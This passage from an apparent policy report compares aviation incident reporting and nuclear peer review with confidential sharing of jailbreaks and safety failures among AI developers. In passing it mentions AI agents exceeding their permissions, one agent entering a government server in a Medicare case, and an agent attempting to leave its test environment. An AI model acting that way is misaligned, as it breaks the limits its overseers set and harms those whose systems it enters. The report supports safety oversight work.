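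The agreement also limits what the recipients do with the information, which the Traffic Light Protocol does not attempt. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses:

- detecting threats and developing intelligence about attackers
- making models safer during development, for example by training them to close a known safety gap
- planning the response to safety and security incidents
- testing models for safety and security risks
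- improving defences against known attacks
- safety research
- writing internal safety policies and compliance procedures
- monitoring systems for misuse or unauthorised access
- finding and fixing weaknesses in the company's own systems

This restricts how competitors may use each other's information, and advertising a rival's flaw is not one of the permitted uses. The restriction is harder to apply when a member learns that a rival's new model has a dangerous capability. The member's engineers then know that the capability is achievable and roughly how advanced the rival is, and they can't forget this when they plan their own research. The Forum's public accounts of the agreement do not mention any penalty for misuse, or explain how a member would detect it.

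The reported results are encouraging but vague. In its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that members had shared jailbreak collections, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. It had also used the agreement to develop test datasets and guidance on requests that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes in biology and cybersecurity. In May 2026 it claimed "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither account gives the number of items shared or an example of a flaw that a member fixed as a result. Some secrecy is unavoidable, but a yearly count of the jailbreaks that members had shared and fixed would reveal little to attackers and make the claim easier to judge.

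A newspaper report suggests that the companies also have commercial reasons to cooperate. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies share information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of a more capable one without permission. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part. There is a safety argument for this exchange. The Forum's executive director told a US House subcommittee that copying can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). But an anonymous source also told the newspaper that US officials estimate unauthorised copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars in profit a year. The exchange shows how easily a safety channel can also protect its members' revenue, although the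 newspaper doesn't establish whether it falls under the 2025 agreement.

The Forum's six members are all American companies. The agreement initially covered only members, though the Forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI developers and is exploring exchanges with governments. If an institute found a jailbreak that also worked on Chinese models, the warning would be unlikely to reach their developers through this channel. Those developers might also be wary of a warning from a group that was trying to catch Chinese companies copying its members' models.

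### Separating the warning from the method

The institute in the example can do better than it could under the Chatham House Rule alone, because it can send different information to different people. It could write a short warning that a certain type of safeguard fails on several companies' models, and name a contact for developers who want to know more. It could label this warning GREEN and define the community as AI developers and AI institutes. It could then send the description of the method separately to safety teams at the affected companies under AMBER+STRICT, with a list of permitted uses like the Forum's. It needn't tell anyone which model it found the flaw in.

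The leak calculation supports separating the warning from the method. A warning sent to 193 recipients would probably leak, but it would contain no instructions. A method sent only to ten companies would have about a 10% chance of leaking on the same assumptions, or more if each company briefed many engineers.

RED would usually be too strict for the method, because an engineer who heard it could not tell her colleagues. RED might suit a first conversation in which the institute asked a company whom to contact.

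A warning can also help attackers. Even a vague one reveals that a weakness exists, and added detail makes it easier to find. Some jailbreaks are so simple that a one-sentence description would be enough to reproduce them. In those cases the institute would have to treat the warning itself as AMBER+STRICT, so fewer developers would receive it.

A foreign AI institute could help protect developers without sending them the jailbreak method. CISA's guide allows recipients of AMBER+STRICT information to use it to protect other organisations, as long as they don't share it. The institute could therefore try the jailbreak on models made in its own country, tell each developer whether its model failed, and test again after the developer changed its safeguards. This would be slower than giving engineers the method, because they would have to guess why their model failed. It would also work only if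 the developers gave the institute access to their models. The institute would still have a working jailbreak that it could use for its own purposes.

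## How aviation limits the use of safety reports

A handling label limits who may see information, but does little to limit what authorised recipients do with it. Civil aviation has about fifty years' experience with use restrictions, which let an authority learn of a mistake without punishing the person who reported it. The best-known example is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, began inviting voluntary safety reports in April 1975. That August it agreed that NASA, the space and aeronautics research agency, would receive them instead.

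### One pilot's report

Suppose an airline pilot mishears a controller, descends to 10,000 feet instead of stopping at 11,000, and passes too close to another aircraft, but nobody is harmed. She can report the mistake on a form, by post or on NASA's website. Controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators have their own forms, and anyone else who notices a hazard can also report it.

Pilots have a reason not to tell the FAA about an incident, because it can fine them or suspend their licences. NASA has no such power. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the current rules, explains that reports go to NASA so that reporters stay anonymous and more of them come forward. The FAA commits not to ask NASA for any report, or for anything else that might reveal who was involved in an incident, and NASA commits not to supply it.

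NASA's staff, who include active and retired pilots as well as retired controllers and mechanics, first check whether each report describes a crime or an accident. They send reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. They leave the names in these reports, so NASA asks people not to use the system for crimes or accidents.

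The pilot's report describes neither, so it stays confidential. A strip of the form has her name and contact details so that an analyst can call her if something is unclear. NASA then stamps the strip with the time, sends it back to her and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything else that could identify her or anyone she mentioned. After that, NASA could not easily give her name to the FAA. The FAA, which has an interest in the claim, states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. The return of the strips makes that easier to believe.

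If a report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and promptly warns the FAA and others. Analysts code reports so that researchers can search for similar events, and NASA publishes many of the edited accounts. NASA does not check whether the accounts are true, according to its *ASRS Database Online*.

### What she gains

The controller may have noticed the wrong altitude as well. If he tells the FAA, it can open a case against the pilot, because it still acts on violations that it learns about from other sources. It may not use her report, or information derived from it, as evidence. It may still find that she broke the rules, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

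- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct showing that she lacks the competence to hold her licence.
- The FAA has not found her to have committed another violation in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

The stamped strip is her proof, and since NASA keeps no copy, she has to look after it.

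The ten-day limit gives a pilot a reason to report a mistake before she knows whether anyone else noticed it, because she may miss the deadline if she waits to find out. If no crime or accident was involved, filing doesn't add to the evidence against her, and it may save her licence if the controller reports the mistake. The scheme therefore works partly as free insurance, which probably brings in reports from people with little interest in improving aviation safety.

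On an early form, the FAA promised to take no disciplinary action over incidents reported within five days. Today the finding of a violation can stand even when the FAA waives the penalty. That finding prevents the pilot from getting another waiver for five years, but she can keep filing reports, and the ban on using them as evidence still applies.

Her two protections also differ in legal strength. A federal regulation bans the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, while the waiver of penalties is a policy set out in a circular that has no legal force of its own. Neither stops an airline from disciplining her or a passenger from suing her, so she has to rely on them not finding out.

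NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to its newsletter, *CALLBACK*. The *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), from the Air Charter Safety Foundation, an industry body, gives an average of 11,000 a month for the first half of 2025, or 132,000 a year at that rate. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, by Wiles, describes an official notice that gives 100,000 a year, apparently a rounded or older figure.

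### The balancing test in Annexes 13 and 19

Outside the United States, the main rules come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards and audits how states apply them. Its standards are annexes to the Chicago Convention, a 1944 treaty. Annex 13 covers the investigation of accidents and incidents. The only purpose of these investigations is to prevent further accidents and incidents, so investigators do not apportion blame.

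Annex 13 protects the records that investigators collect, including witness statements, cockpit recordings, medical details and investigators' own opinions. A state may not release them for other purposes unless its judicial authority decides that disclosure "outweighs the adverse domestic and international impact" on that investigation or future ones. *Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport & Anor* (Singh, 2016), an English ruling on an air-show crash, quotes the full text. Annex 13 does not specify what benefit disclosure must bring, so national laws do. British regulations refer to the interests of justice, and an EU regulation of 2010 on accident investigations refers to the benefits of disclosure for any purpose the law permits.

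ICAO's Annex 19, introduced in 2013, covers managing safety before an accident happens. Since 2019 it has required states to protect voluntary safety reports, and it recommends that they protect mandatory ones too. An authority may make an exception if the facts reasonably indicate gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a crime. The authority may also release data when justice or safety requires it, but only if the benefits outweigh the likely harm to the future supply of data.

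The distinction between voluntary and mandatory reports is older than Annex 19. The Scottish judge Jones (2015), in *Frank Mulholland QC, The Lord Advocate*, noted that Annex 13 expressly recommended a non-punitive system only for voluntary reporting. A state can therefore require operators to report serious events without promising them anything in return, and protect reports of smaller events it would otherwise never hear about.

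These protections depend on the national law that implements them. In 1997 New Zealand's Court of Appeal considered a police request for a cockpit recording from a crash that had killed five people. New Zealand had not written Annex 13's provisions into its own law, which protected recordings only during the safety investigation. The court therefore did not have to consider how releasing the recording might affect future investigations.

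Under the EU regulation of 2010, a member state may share records with another for purposes other than safety only as far as its own law permits, and the receiving authorities must consult the sender before disclosing them. Consultation is weaker than originator control because the receiving state can hear the sender's objection and still follow its own law.

### Honest error and gross negligence

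The European Union's main rule on reporting is Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015. It requires pilots, controllers, engineers and other aviation professionals to report listed safety events within 72 hours, and it sets up voluntary channels for everything else. Authorities may use the reports only to maintain or improve aviation safety, not to attribute blame. When they learn of an unpremeditated or inadvertent breach of the law only because someone reported it, they must not start proceedings. As in the United States, they can still act on what they learn from other sources.

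The regulation also binds employers, which the American system does not do. An airline may not penalise staff for what they report, and it must adopt internal rules that explain how it will ensure this.

These rules rest on an idea called "just culture". People should not be punished for actions, omissions or decisions that are in line with their experience and training, but an organisation should not tolerate gross negligence, deliberate violations or destructive acts. The European Commission already used almost the same definition in a 2009 document that Jones quotes. A controller who misreads a label on a crowded screen would normally be protected, but one who left his desk during a busy shift, knowing that nobody was covering it, probably would not.

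Robert Bishton, a British regulator, explained the reasoning in evidence to Jones's court. He said that only a small proportion of unsafe acts are deliberate, and that an amnesty for all unsafe acts would lack credibility. But pilots have to decide whether to report before anyone has decided whether they will be protected. Regulation 376/2014 tries to reduce this uncertainty by removing protection only for wilful misconduct, or for a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" together with a profound failure of professional responsibility. However, its ban on proceedings does not override national criminal law, so a reporter whom the aviation authority protects can still be prosecuted.

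### What a rise in reports proves

Denmark's experience is the usual evidence that such protections work. In 2001 its parliament passed a law that made reporting compulsory, confidential and non-punitive. Reporters had immunity if they filed within 72 hours, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage or negligence due to alcohol or drugs. Officials who broke confidentiality could be punished. Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, received about 980 reports from controllers in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming too close to each other rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50.

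The smaller rise, in reports of aircraft coming too close, is more informative. If this happened about equally often in both years, controllers reported at most a third of the cases in the first year, since they reported 45 in the second. Most of the other new reports must have described less serious events, which controllers had rarely reported before. The figures come from the company that ran the scheme. They cannot show which part of the law increased reporting, because Denmark introduced the duty to report, the immunity and the confidentiality together.

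A rise in reports does not mean that flying has become more dangerous or safer, because the number of reports depends on both how many events occur and what share of them people report. If 1,000 events occur in one year and people report 2% of them, the authority receives 20 reports. If 800 occur the next year and people report half, it receives 400, even though fewer events occurred.

NASA gives a similar warning about its own data. Near collisions may seem more common in one area only because pilots there know about the reporting system and are more willing to use it. The data do establish a minimum number of events, assuming that the reports are accurate and nobody has counted an event twice.

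A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs a programme through which staff at its member firms report safety problems. Monthly submissions fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation suggests that better training and compliance, and the end of the winter weather and holiday traffic, may explain the fall, but accepts that staff may have become less likely to report problems.

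A fall in reporting at Schiphol airport in Amsterdam is easier to explain. A crew abandoned a take-off after seeing another aircraft being towed across the runway, and the investigation found that the controller had misjudged the towed aircraft's position. Staff had described the incident through a reporting system. Almost two years later, prosecutors charged four people, including the controller, and courts convicted three of them. Controllers' reports fell by 50% during the legal proceedings, according to the European Commission's 2009 document. Without a comparison with controllers elsewhere, other causes could account for some of the fall, but the airport's incidents are unlikely to have halved just when controllers had a reason to fear reporting them.

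### When courts released the records

In May 2011 Orlando Rogers died when the 1940 Tiger Moth biplane in which he was a passenger crashed in Dorset. His mother and sister sued the pilot, Scott Hoyle, and relied on the published report of the British government's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. Hoyle denied attempting a loop and blamed a jammed rudder pedal. According to Leggatt (2013), in *Rogers & Anor v Hoyle*, the report contained witness accounts of the aircraft beginning a loop. It also recorded that Hoyle had left out several crucial steps when asked how to recover from a spin, so an answer he gave to help prevent accidents became evidence in a claim for damages.

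Hoyle's lawyer conceded that nothing in the rules on air accident investigations prevented courts from using the published report, and relied instead on the general law of evidence. Leggatt admitted the report, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2014. The report is a public document, but the records behind it are not, as Clarke explained in *Scott Hoyle v Julia Mary Rogers and Another* (2014). The government and the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, had warned that the decision would harm future investigations. The court replied that litigants already used the reports to build their cases, without any apparent effect on the investigators' work, according to HFW's *Landmark English Court of Appeal decision upholds admissibility of accident investigation reports* (2014). HFW, which represented the association, adds that the British rules on marine accidents,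 unlike the aviation rules, exclude such reports from court proceedings.

The Scottish case concerned a protected record, the cockpit voice and flight data recorder of a Super Puma helicopter. The helicopter was carrying 18 people from an oil rig in August 2013 when it crashed into the sea near Sumburgh in Shetland, killing four passengers. Investigators found no sign of a technical fault. The Lord Advocate, Scotland's chief prosecutor, asked for the recorder so that experts could assess the crew's performance. The two pilots and their union objected. The chief investigator warned that if courts routinely released recordings, pilots might be tempted to switch the recorders off, as he said they had often done in the early 1970s.

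Jones ordered the release. He thought investigators would still get recordings without crews' goodwill, because crews face criminal penalties if they don't keep the recorders running. He found the evidence about the 1970s "unimpressive" and expected no harm to future investigations, so he saw nothing to weigh against disclosure. But he limited who could analyse the recordings and required anyone using the voice recording in court to remove irrelevant private conversation. He also said that a request for witness statements might well fail, because investigators need witnesses to cooperate. The union appealed, as The Shetland Times' *Balpa appeals decision to release black box data* reported.

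The following year an English court ruled on that kind of request. In August 2015 a vintage jet crashed onto a road during an air show at Shoreham, killing eleven people. The pilot, Andrew Hill, survived, and the police asked the investigators for the statements he had given them. The judge, Singh, thought it "almost inconceivable" that a court could properly order the release of such statements. He reasoned that people would become less candid with investigators, and that it would be unfair to give the police answers that investigators had the power to compel, especially since the police could interview Hill themselves.

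Singh did release film from two cameras in the cockpit, although no law had required anyone to install them. The cameras were there for leisure and commercial reasons, so he did not expect pilots to stop using them. Both judges therefore asked whether disclosure would deprive future investigators of similar evidence. They found that it would not where the law required a recording or someone had made it for other purposes, but that it might where investigators depended on a person's willingness to talk.

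Neither judge had measurements of how disclosure affects people's behaviour. In 2010 a Canadian court upheld an order to release a cockpit recording partly because there was no evidence of such an effect, while Singh treated the effect on witnesses as obvious. The outcome can therefore depend on how a judge thinks people are likely to react to disclosure.

A jury acquitted Hill in March 2019. The police returned the film after the criminal proceedings ended, as the order required, but kept copies. According to a later High Court judgment, the chief constable accepted that this was a serious breach. In 2022 the court also refused to let the coroner examining the deaths use protected material that the jury had seen in open court, according to UK Inquest Law Blog's *A Coroner may not use protected material from an aircrash investigation*. A restriction on use can therefore still bind at least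 official users after the information becomes public. But the police kept their copies despite a court order, so someone also needs to check that recipients keep their promises about use.

### Few developers, easily recognised

NASA can publish an account of an unnamed pilot who misheard an altitude without revealing who it was, because thousands of pilots might have done the same. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 agreement, however, covered only six companies, so an outsider would have at least a 1 in 6 chance of guessing which one had suffered a particular failure, even if the report revealed nothing about its source. NASA's method of removing identifying details works badly for these companies, because engineers often need those details.

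The American system also protects individuals, whereas most proposals for AI would protect companies. NASA noted in a 2025 filing that its reports come from individuals, not business entities. A pilot who files a report is protecting a licence that the FAA can suspend. An AI scientist usually has no such licence and more to fear from her employer, who may recognise her report even without her name. The EU's ban on retaliation by employers would help her more than NASA's methods, because it would still apply if her employer recognised her report.

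A waiver of penalties is useful only if an authority can impose them. The UK AI Security Institute, like NASA, cannot punish people who confide in it. But it has no partner like the FAA, which can waive penalties and also require airlines to fix hazards that keep appearing in the reports. The Australian committee's proposal is closer to the aviation model because it involves regulators that can impose penalties.

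The analogy with aviation holds best for recurring events. When many pilots misread the same confusing chart, the FAA can learn from their reports that it should change the chart. Some AI failures also recur. People try similar jailbreaks on many models, and AI agents at different companies may exceed their permissions in similar ways. Collecting such cases could reveal a pattern that no single company had noticed. It would help much less with a dangerous ability that appears for the first time in one unreleased model, because there would be only one case to study and the report could have come from only one company.

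In the Medicare case, OpenAI would not have met the FAA's conditions. The company emailed Services Australia at least 29 days after recording the intrusion, and the limit for a pilot is ten days. If the staff receiving the report had thought the agent's entry into the server might be a crime, they would have passed the report on with the company's name attached. Aviation treats people most leniently when they quickly report near misses and minor breaches. A similar rule for AI would protect a company that reports an agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment, but a company whose agent had opened a government's files would have to notify the authorities without any promise of immunity.

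An international version for AI would need more than an agreement between institutes. NASA and the FAA belong to the same government, and a regulation limits how the FAA can use the reports. If a British institute passed a company's test results to a foreign one, a prosecutor there could ask for them, and a local court would decide under its own law whether to release them. In aviation, ICAO's members have agreed in Annex 13 that a court should consider the harm to future investigations. AI institutes have no equivalent, so a foreign court might not have to consider whether disclosure would stop companies from sharing their results.

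## How nuclear states and operators review each other in confidence

Aviation's rules mostly protect a person who reports a mistake to an authority at home. After an explosion destroyed a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986, nuclear states and companies went further and began to let foreigners examine their safety work and criticise it in private. They had a strong reason to, because engineers elsewhere in the Soviet Union had seen weaknesses in the same type of reactor years earlier.

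### Two warnings before Chernobyl

The Chernobyl plant used RBMK reactors, a Soviet design cooled by boiling water. Under some conditions, extra steam in the core raised the reactor's power, which produced yet more steam. Operators controlled the power with rods that absorb neutrons, the particles that keep the nuclear reaction going. In an emergency, they could drive all the rods into the core to stop the reaction.

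In November 1975 an accident at the Leningrad nuclear plant released radioactive material from the first RBMK, the reactor design also used at Chernobyl. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in one of the tubes that held the fuel. But the experts whom the responsible ministry appointed afterwards recommended a faster shutdown system, so they evidently understood that the design was at fault. Nobody told the people who ran the other RBMK plants. A later Soviet commission set this out in a study reprinted in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The advisory group also concluded that Chernobyl's staff did not know what had caused the Leningrad accident because operating organisations did not exchange information.

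After the Leningrad accident, operators were given a new rule but not the full reason for it. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the operating regulations now set a minimum "reactivity margin", and operators had to shut the reactor down if the rods still available in the core amounted to fewer than 15. Staff at Chernobyl thought this rule helped them spread the power evenly. The designers had not explained that the margin also determined whether an emergency shutdown would work. On the night of the Chernobyl accident, the operators let the margin fall below the limit. The Soviet commission thought they might have acted differently if they had understood the danger.

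A further warning came in late 1983, when engineers starting up new reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl itself found that inserting the emergency rods could briefly increase the reaction. Each rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully raised rod came down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, and water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does. The chief designer informed every RBMK plant and announced a limit on how many rods operators could raise fully, but nobody imposed the limit and he did not correct the rods. Many people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never occur, but almost all of those conditions occurred in April 1986. The advisory group thinks inserting the rods probably contributed decisively to the explosion, though it accepts that the exact trigger may never be known.

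Better protection for people who report problems might have helped after the Leningrad accident, when only a small circle knew the true cause. It would have done little about the control rods, because the plants received the warning about them and ignored it. Somebody also has to ask those who receive a warning what they did about it.

The international meeting that examined the accident, in Vienna in August 1986, had a similar problem. Soviet experts blamed the operators and did not mention the flaw in the rods. The advisory group found their account plausible and published a report based on it. Western analysts then suggested that the rods had played a part, and Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. In its 1992 report, the group put more of the blame on the design and accepted that some of the operators' supposed violations had not broken any rules. Foreign experts can ask good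 questions and still be misled if the host decides which documents they see.

### A review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety

States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, and it took effect in 1996. It covers civil nuclear power plants on land. It does not cover the inspections that check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons, which have secrecy rules of their own. Its parties agree to review one another's safety work, normally every three years. The IAEA organises the meetings, but the judgements come from the other states. The IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024) gives the timetable:

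- About 19 months before the review meeting, the parties divide into country groups and elect people to run them. These officers may not serve in their own country's group.
- Seven and a half months before, each state submits a national report on how it meets its obligations.
- Up to four months before, any state may send written questions about any other state's report.
- One month before, the answers are due.
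- At the meeting, each state presents its report to its country group and answers further questions. The group then agrees a review of that state, which records good practices, challenges and any disagreement.
- In the final session, all the parties adopt a summary report by consensus and publish it.

The 2026 meeting had seven country groups, each including states with large nuclear programmes, small ones and none. A state from another group may join the discussion of a report if it has sent written questions about it, and other parties may watch. All parties can read every national report and every group's conclusions on a secure website. The confidentiality therefore keeps out the public but not foreign governments, so it would poorly suit an official who fears a rival state more than her own country's newspapers.

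The reviews are polite but include substantial criticism. In 2026 the groups identified 164 challenges and 57 suggestions, about as many in total as the 22 good practices and 207 areas of good performance, according to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026). Switzerland received four areas of good performance and one challenge, a possible long-term shortage of technical experts. The public knows this because ENSI, the Swiss nuclear regulator, announced it in *CNS Review Meeting 2026* (2026), since a state can publish criticism of itself without revealing who made it.

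Adopting the summary by consensus gives every party some power to soften it. The 2026 summary records that one unnamed party could only partly fulfil its obligations because it had lost control of a nuclear installation in an armed conflict. That party was Ukraine, whose Zaporizhzhia plant Russia occupies. A footnote adds that some parties disagreed with the reporting on the plant. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) was much blunter, and blamed Russia's presence at the plant for preventing Ukraine's authorities from regulating it. ENSI describes long, hard-fought negotiations over the summary, in which the parties agreed only after Swiss mediation.

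### What Article 27 keeps secret

Article 27 of the *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* (Centre for International Law, 1994) makes the content of the review debates confidential. It also lets states withhold information that their own laws protect, such as trade secrets and security information. If a state shares such information and identifies it as protected, the others must keep it confidential and may use it only for the purpose for which it was provided.

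The IAEA says the debates are secret to allow frank discussion. It treats the national reports as confidential for the same reason, although it encourages states to publish them. At the 2008 review meeting, the parties agreed to make the process more transparent. Since the 2017 meeting, the IAEA has published each national report within 90 days after the meeting unless the state objects. A state could previously keep its report secret by doing nothing, but now it has to object, and anyone who looks at the list can see that its report is missing.

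Some national reports still become public only after the review meeting. When the 2026 meeting opened, 85 parties had submitted reports but only 12 were on the IAEA's public website, though some states had published theirs at home. The NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), which the American nuclear regulator prepared with an institute that represents the operators, was complete in August 2025 but has a publication date of May 2026, after the meeting. A local scientist who spotted an error in a report published this late could not have alerted the foreign reviewers before they questioned her government. Journalists may attend the opening session and part of the closing one, and question the officers at a press conference, but they do not attend the country group sessions.

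### Operators, event reports and safety missions

The Convention mainly examines states and their regulators. Other channels look more closely at individual plants and events.

| Channel | Who supplies the criticism or information | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Convention reviews | Other states | All parties. The public sees the summary, and national reports unless the state objects. |
| Peer reviews by the World Association of Nuclear Operators | Staff from other nuclear plants | The association's members |
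| International Reporting System for Operating Experience | Participating national bodies | Participating bodies |
| The IAEA's operational safety missions | International experts whom the state invites | The public after a set period, unless the state objects |

Nuclear companies founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, in response to Chernobyl. Every organisation that runs a nuclear power plant belongs to it. WANO carried out its first peer review at Hungary's Paks plant in 1992 and has completed more than 1,000 since, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*.

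WANO's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) describes how a team reviews a new reactor before it starts. The plant assesses itself and sends the team the results at least a month before the visit. For a few weeks the reviewers interview staff and watch them work. Each day they show their notes to the plant's managers, who can correct factual errors. A senior employee of the plant joins the team as a full member, helps it understand the evidence and challenges its conclusions. At the end the team leader presents the weaknesses to the company's chief executives. The plant's managers discuss each criticism with the reviewer who raised it, so candour within the team doesn't depend on hiding who made it.

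A WANO official quoted in World Nuclear News' *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators* argues that WANO's reviewers can be "far more aggressive and forthright" because their findings stay confidential. He says the IAEA, by contrast, has to publicise what its missions find. That overstates the difference, because a state can object to publication. He also has an interest in defending WANO's secrecy, and outsiders can't compare the two sets of reports to see which is harsher.

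After each review, WANO gives the plant a confidential score for its overall safety, as Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) reported, and at its general meetings chief executives discuss the industry's performance openly among themselves. An executive whose plants do badly may be embarrassed in front of the peers whose opinion matters most professionally. A confidential body can impose this penalty without any legal power. But WANO has no direct association with governments. A regulator sees a plant's results only if the plant shares them within WANO's rules, and people living near a poorly rated plant don't learn its score.

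The International Reporting System covers individual events rather than whole plants. National bodies report what happened and what they learned, and only participants can read the full reports. According to the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), a group of regulators at the agency uses the system to recommend steps such as new safety assessments, more research or changes to inspections. Such a system could have passed the lesson of the Leningrad accident on to Chernobyl, but only if the report had given the true cause rather than the story about a manufacturing defect, which would have spread just as easily.

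The IAEA's operational safety missions examine a plant at the request of its government, which normally applies 18 to 24 months ahead. Experts from different regions compare what they see with the IAEA's published safety standards, make recommendations, and may return to check progress. The IAEA keeps a database of the mission reports it has released since 1991. If a plant lets WANO see the mission's report, WANO may narrow its own review to avoid repeating the work.

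### What the numbers and Fukushima reveal

Membership of the Convention has grown. In 1999, 45 parties attended the first review meeting, and in 2026, 87 of the 98 parties attended. But 13 parties sent no national report in 2026, 11 sent theirs late, and 33 asked no written questions. The Convention on Nuclear Safety notes that the presidents of the previous review meetings had also complained about partial participation.

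These failures matter less than they first appear to, because none of the 13 states that sent no report runs a nuclear power plant. China's late report is more serious, because China has one of the largest fleets of reactors in the world and a late report leaves other states less time to write questions. The written stage otherwise worked well. The parties asked 5,481 questions and answered all but 79, although this count does not show how many answers were evasive. However, the country groups applied different standards when they awarded good practices, despite checklists meant to prevent this.

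Evidence that the reviews make plants safer is thin. *Nuclear Safety* (2010), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that most member countries thought the Convention strengthened safety. These countries were judging a process they took part in, so this is evidence of satisfaction more than of safety. WANO slides in a 2023 file from Japan's Atomic Energy Commission describe the industry's overall performance as improving slowly, but also report increases in significant events and in losses of outside electricity supply. These trends are hard to interpret because nobody knows how the same plants would have performed without reviews.

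The hardest case for these systems is the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, when a tsunami cut off the power for cooling and three reactors melted down. Japan belonged to the Convention, and the plant's operator belonged to WANO. In 2007 an IAEA team had advised Japan to clarify the roles of its two nuclear safety bodies, but Japan did not replace them with an independent regulator until 2012. Clearer roles might not have led anyone to build better tsunami defences. But the advice was sensible, and the government that had invited it did not have to follow it.

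Both systems then reviewed their own practices. WANO's commission on the accident recommended changes to its peer reviews and steps to improve its credibility, and the members approved them unanimously in October 2011, according to WANO (2015). WANO moved from a goal of reviewing each reactor at least once every six years to a review every four years, with a follow-up visit after two. More recently, it has started collecting about 60 indicators from each reactor every quarter, such as whether maintenance backlogs are growing, to notice a decline between visits.

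The Convention's parties held a special meeting in August 2012 to ask whether the treaty was still adequate. Switzerland later proposed amending it, but in 2015 the parties instead adopted the Vienna Declaration, a set of principles on preventing accidents and limiting their effects. States now address these principles in their national reports, so the Convention's reviewers have a clearer standard to apply. WANO's reviewers see plants more often, but neither group can order a plant to change anything.

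### Reviewing AI institutes and developers

AI institutes could copy the Convention's written stage with little difficulty. Each institute could describe how it tests models and protects companies' secrets, then answer questions from foreign institutes by a fixed date and discuss the answers in a closed session. This would not reveal any company's test results, so the institute would not need companies' consent. The institutes could also adopt the Convention's rule that reports become public unless their authors object.

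Developers are harder to review, partly because AI changes faster than nuclear plants do. Even for reactors, a three-year cycle can be too slow. If a review meeting had taken place just before engineers discovered the flaw in the rods in late 1983, the next would have fallen in late 1986, after the explosion. AI companies may release several models between two such meetings. WANO's reviews of new reactors are a better example to follow because their timing depends on an event. They usually take place one or two months before workers first load fuel, and the plant should fix any serious weakness before the reactor starts. An AI developer could invite reviewers before it releases a model, or before it lets a model work unsupervised on the company's own systems.

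Reviewers would also need agreed criteria to judge the developer against. IAEA missions use the agency's safety standards, and WANO has written objectives for each area it examines. Without such criteria, the company can dismiss a visiting team's opinions as a difference in taste.

The Leningrad accident was directly relevant to Chernobyl because both plants used the same design. AI developers train different models, and while some jailbreaks work on several of them, other failures come from the way one company trained one model. The comparison fits better where many organisations run the same model, as can happen when a developer publishes a model's weights so that anyone can run a copy. If a hospital discovers that its copy fails dangerously, a bank with another copy needs to know. The developer is then in the position of the reactor's chief designer. It may be the only party that can tell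 all the users, and one notice will not ensure that they act on it.

Commercial rivalry is a bigger obstacle. A Hungarian plant loses little when a Japanese engineer studies its maintenance, because the two companies don't sell electricity to the same customers. The leading AI developers compete for the same customers worldwide. An engineer from a rival firm who spent two weeks in a laboratory would learn its plans, and the visit could raise problems under competition law. Staff from AI institutes or universities would pose less of a risk, but they would know less about how a company runs its largest models from day to day. Retired employees might be a reasonable compromise for a few years, until their knowledge became outdated.

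The World Association of Nuclear Operators can choose reviewers from the operators of more than 400 reactors. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so a company that wrote a harsh review could expect to be reviewed soon afterwards by the company it had criticised. Both would have a reason to be lenient, and secrecy would make this hard for outsiders to notice.

Nuclear companies accept these reviews partly because they learned from Chernobyl that an accident at one plant harms them all. AI companies may feel the same about a disaster such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, since governments would probably respond by restricting every developer. They have less reason to worry about a competitor's ordinary failures, which may bring them customers. Confidential reviews between developers are therefore most likely to work if they concentrate on the worst risks and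 leave out general product quality.

Any such scheme should also keep a list of the warnings it issues, so that it can follow them up. Under the Convention, states are expected to report what they have done about challenges from earlier meetings, and WANO makes a follow-up visit two years after a review. If an institute warned six developers about a jailbreak, it could ask each of them at the next meeting whether it had tested its models and what it had changed. Nobody in the Soviet Union appears to have asked the RBMK plants such questions between 1983 and 1986.

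## Binding secrecy duties and penalties for breach

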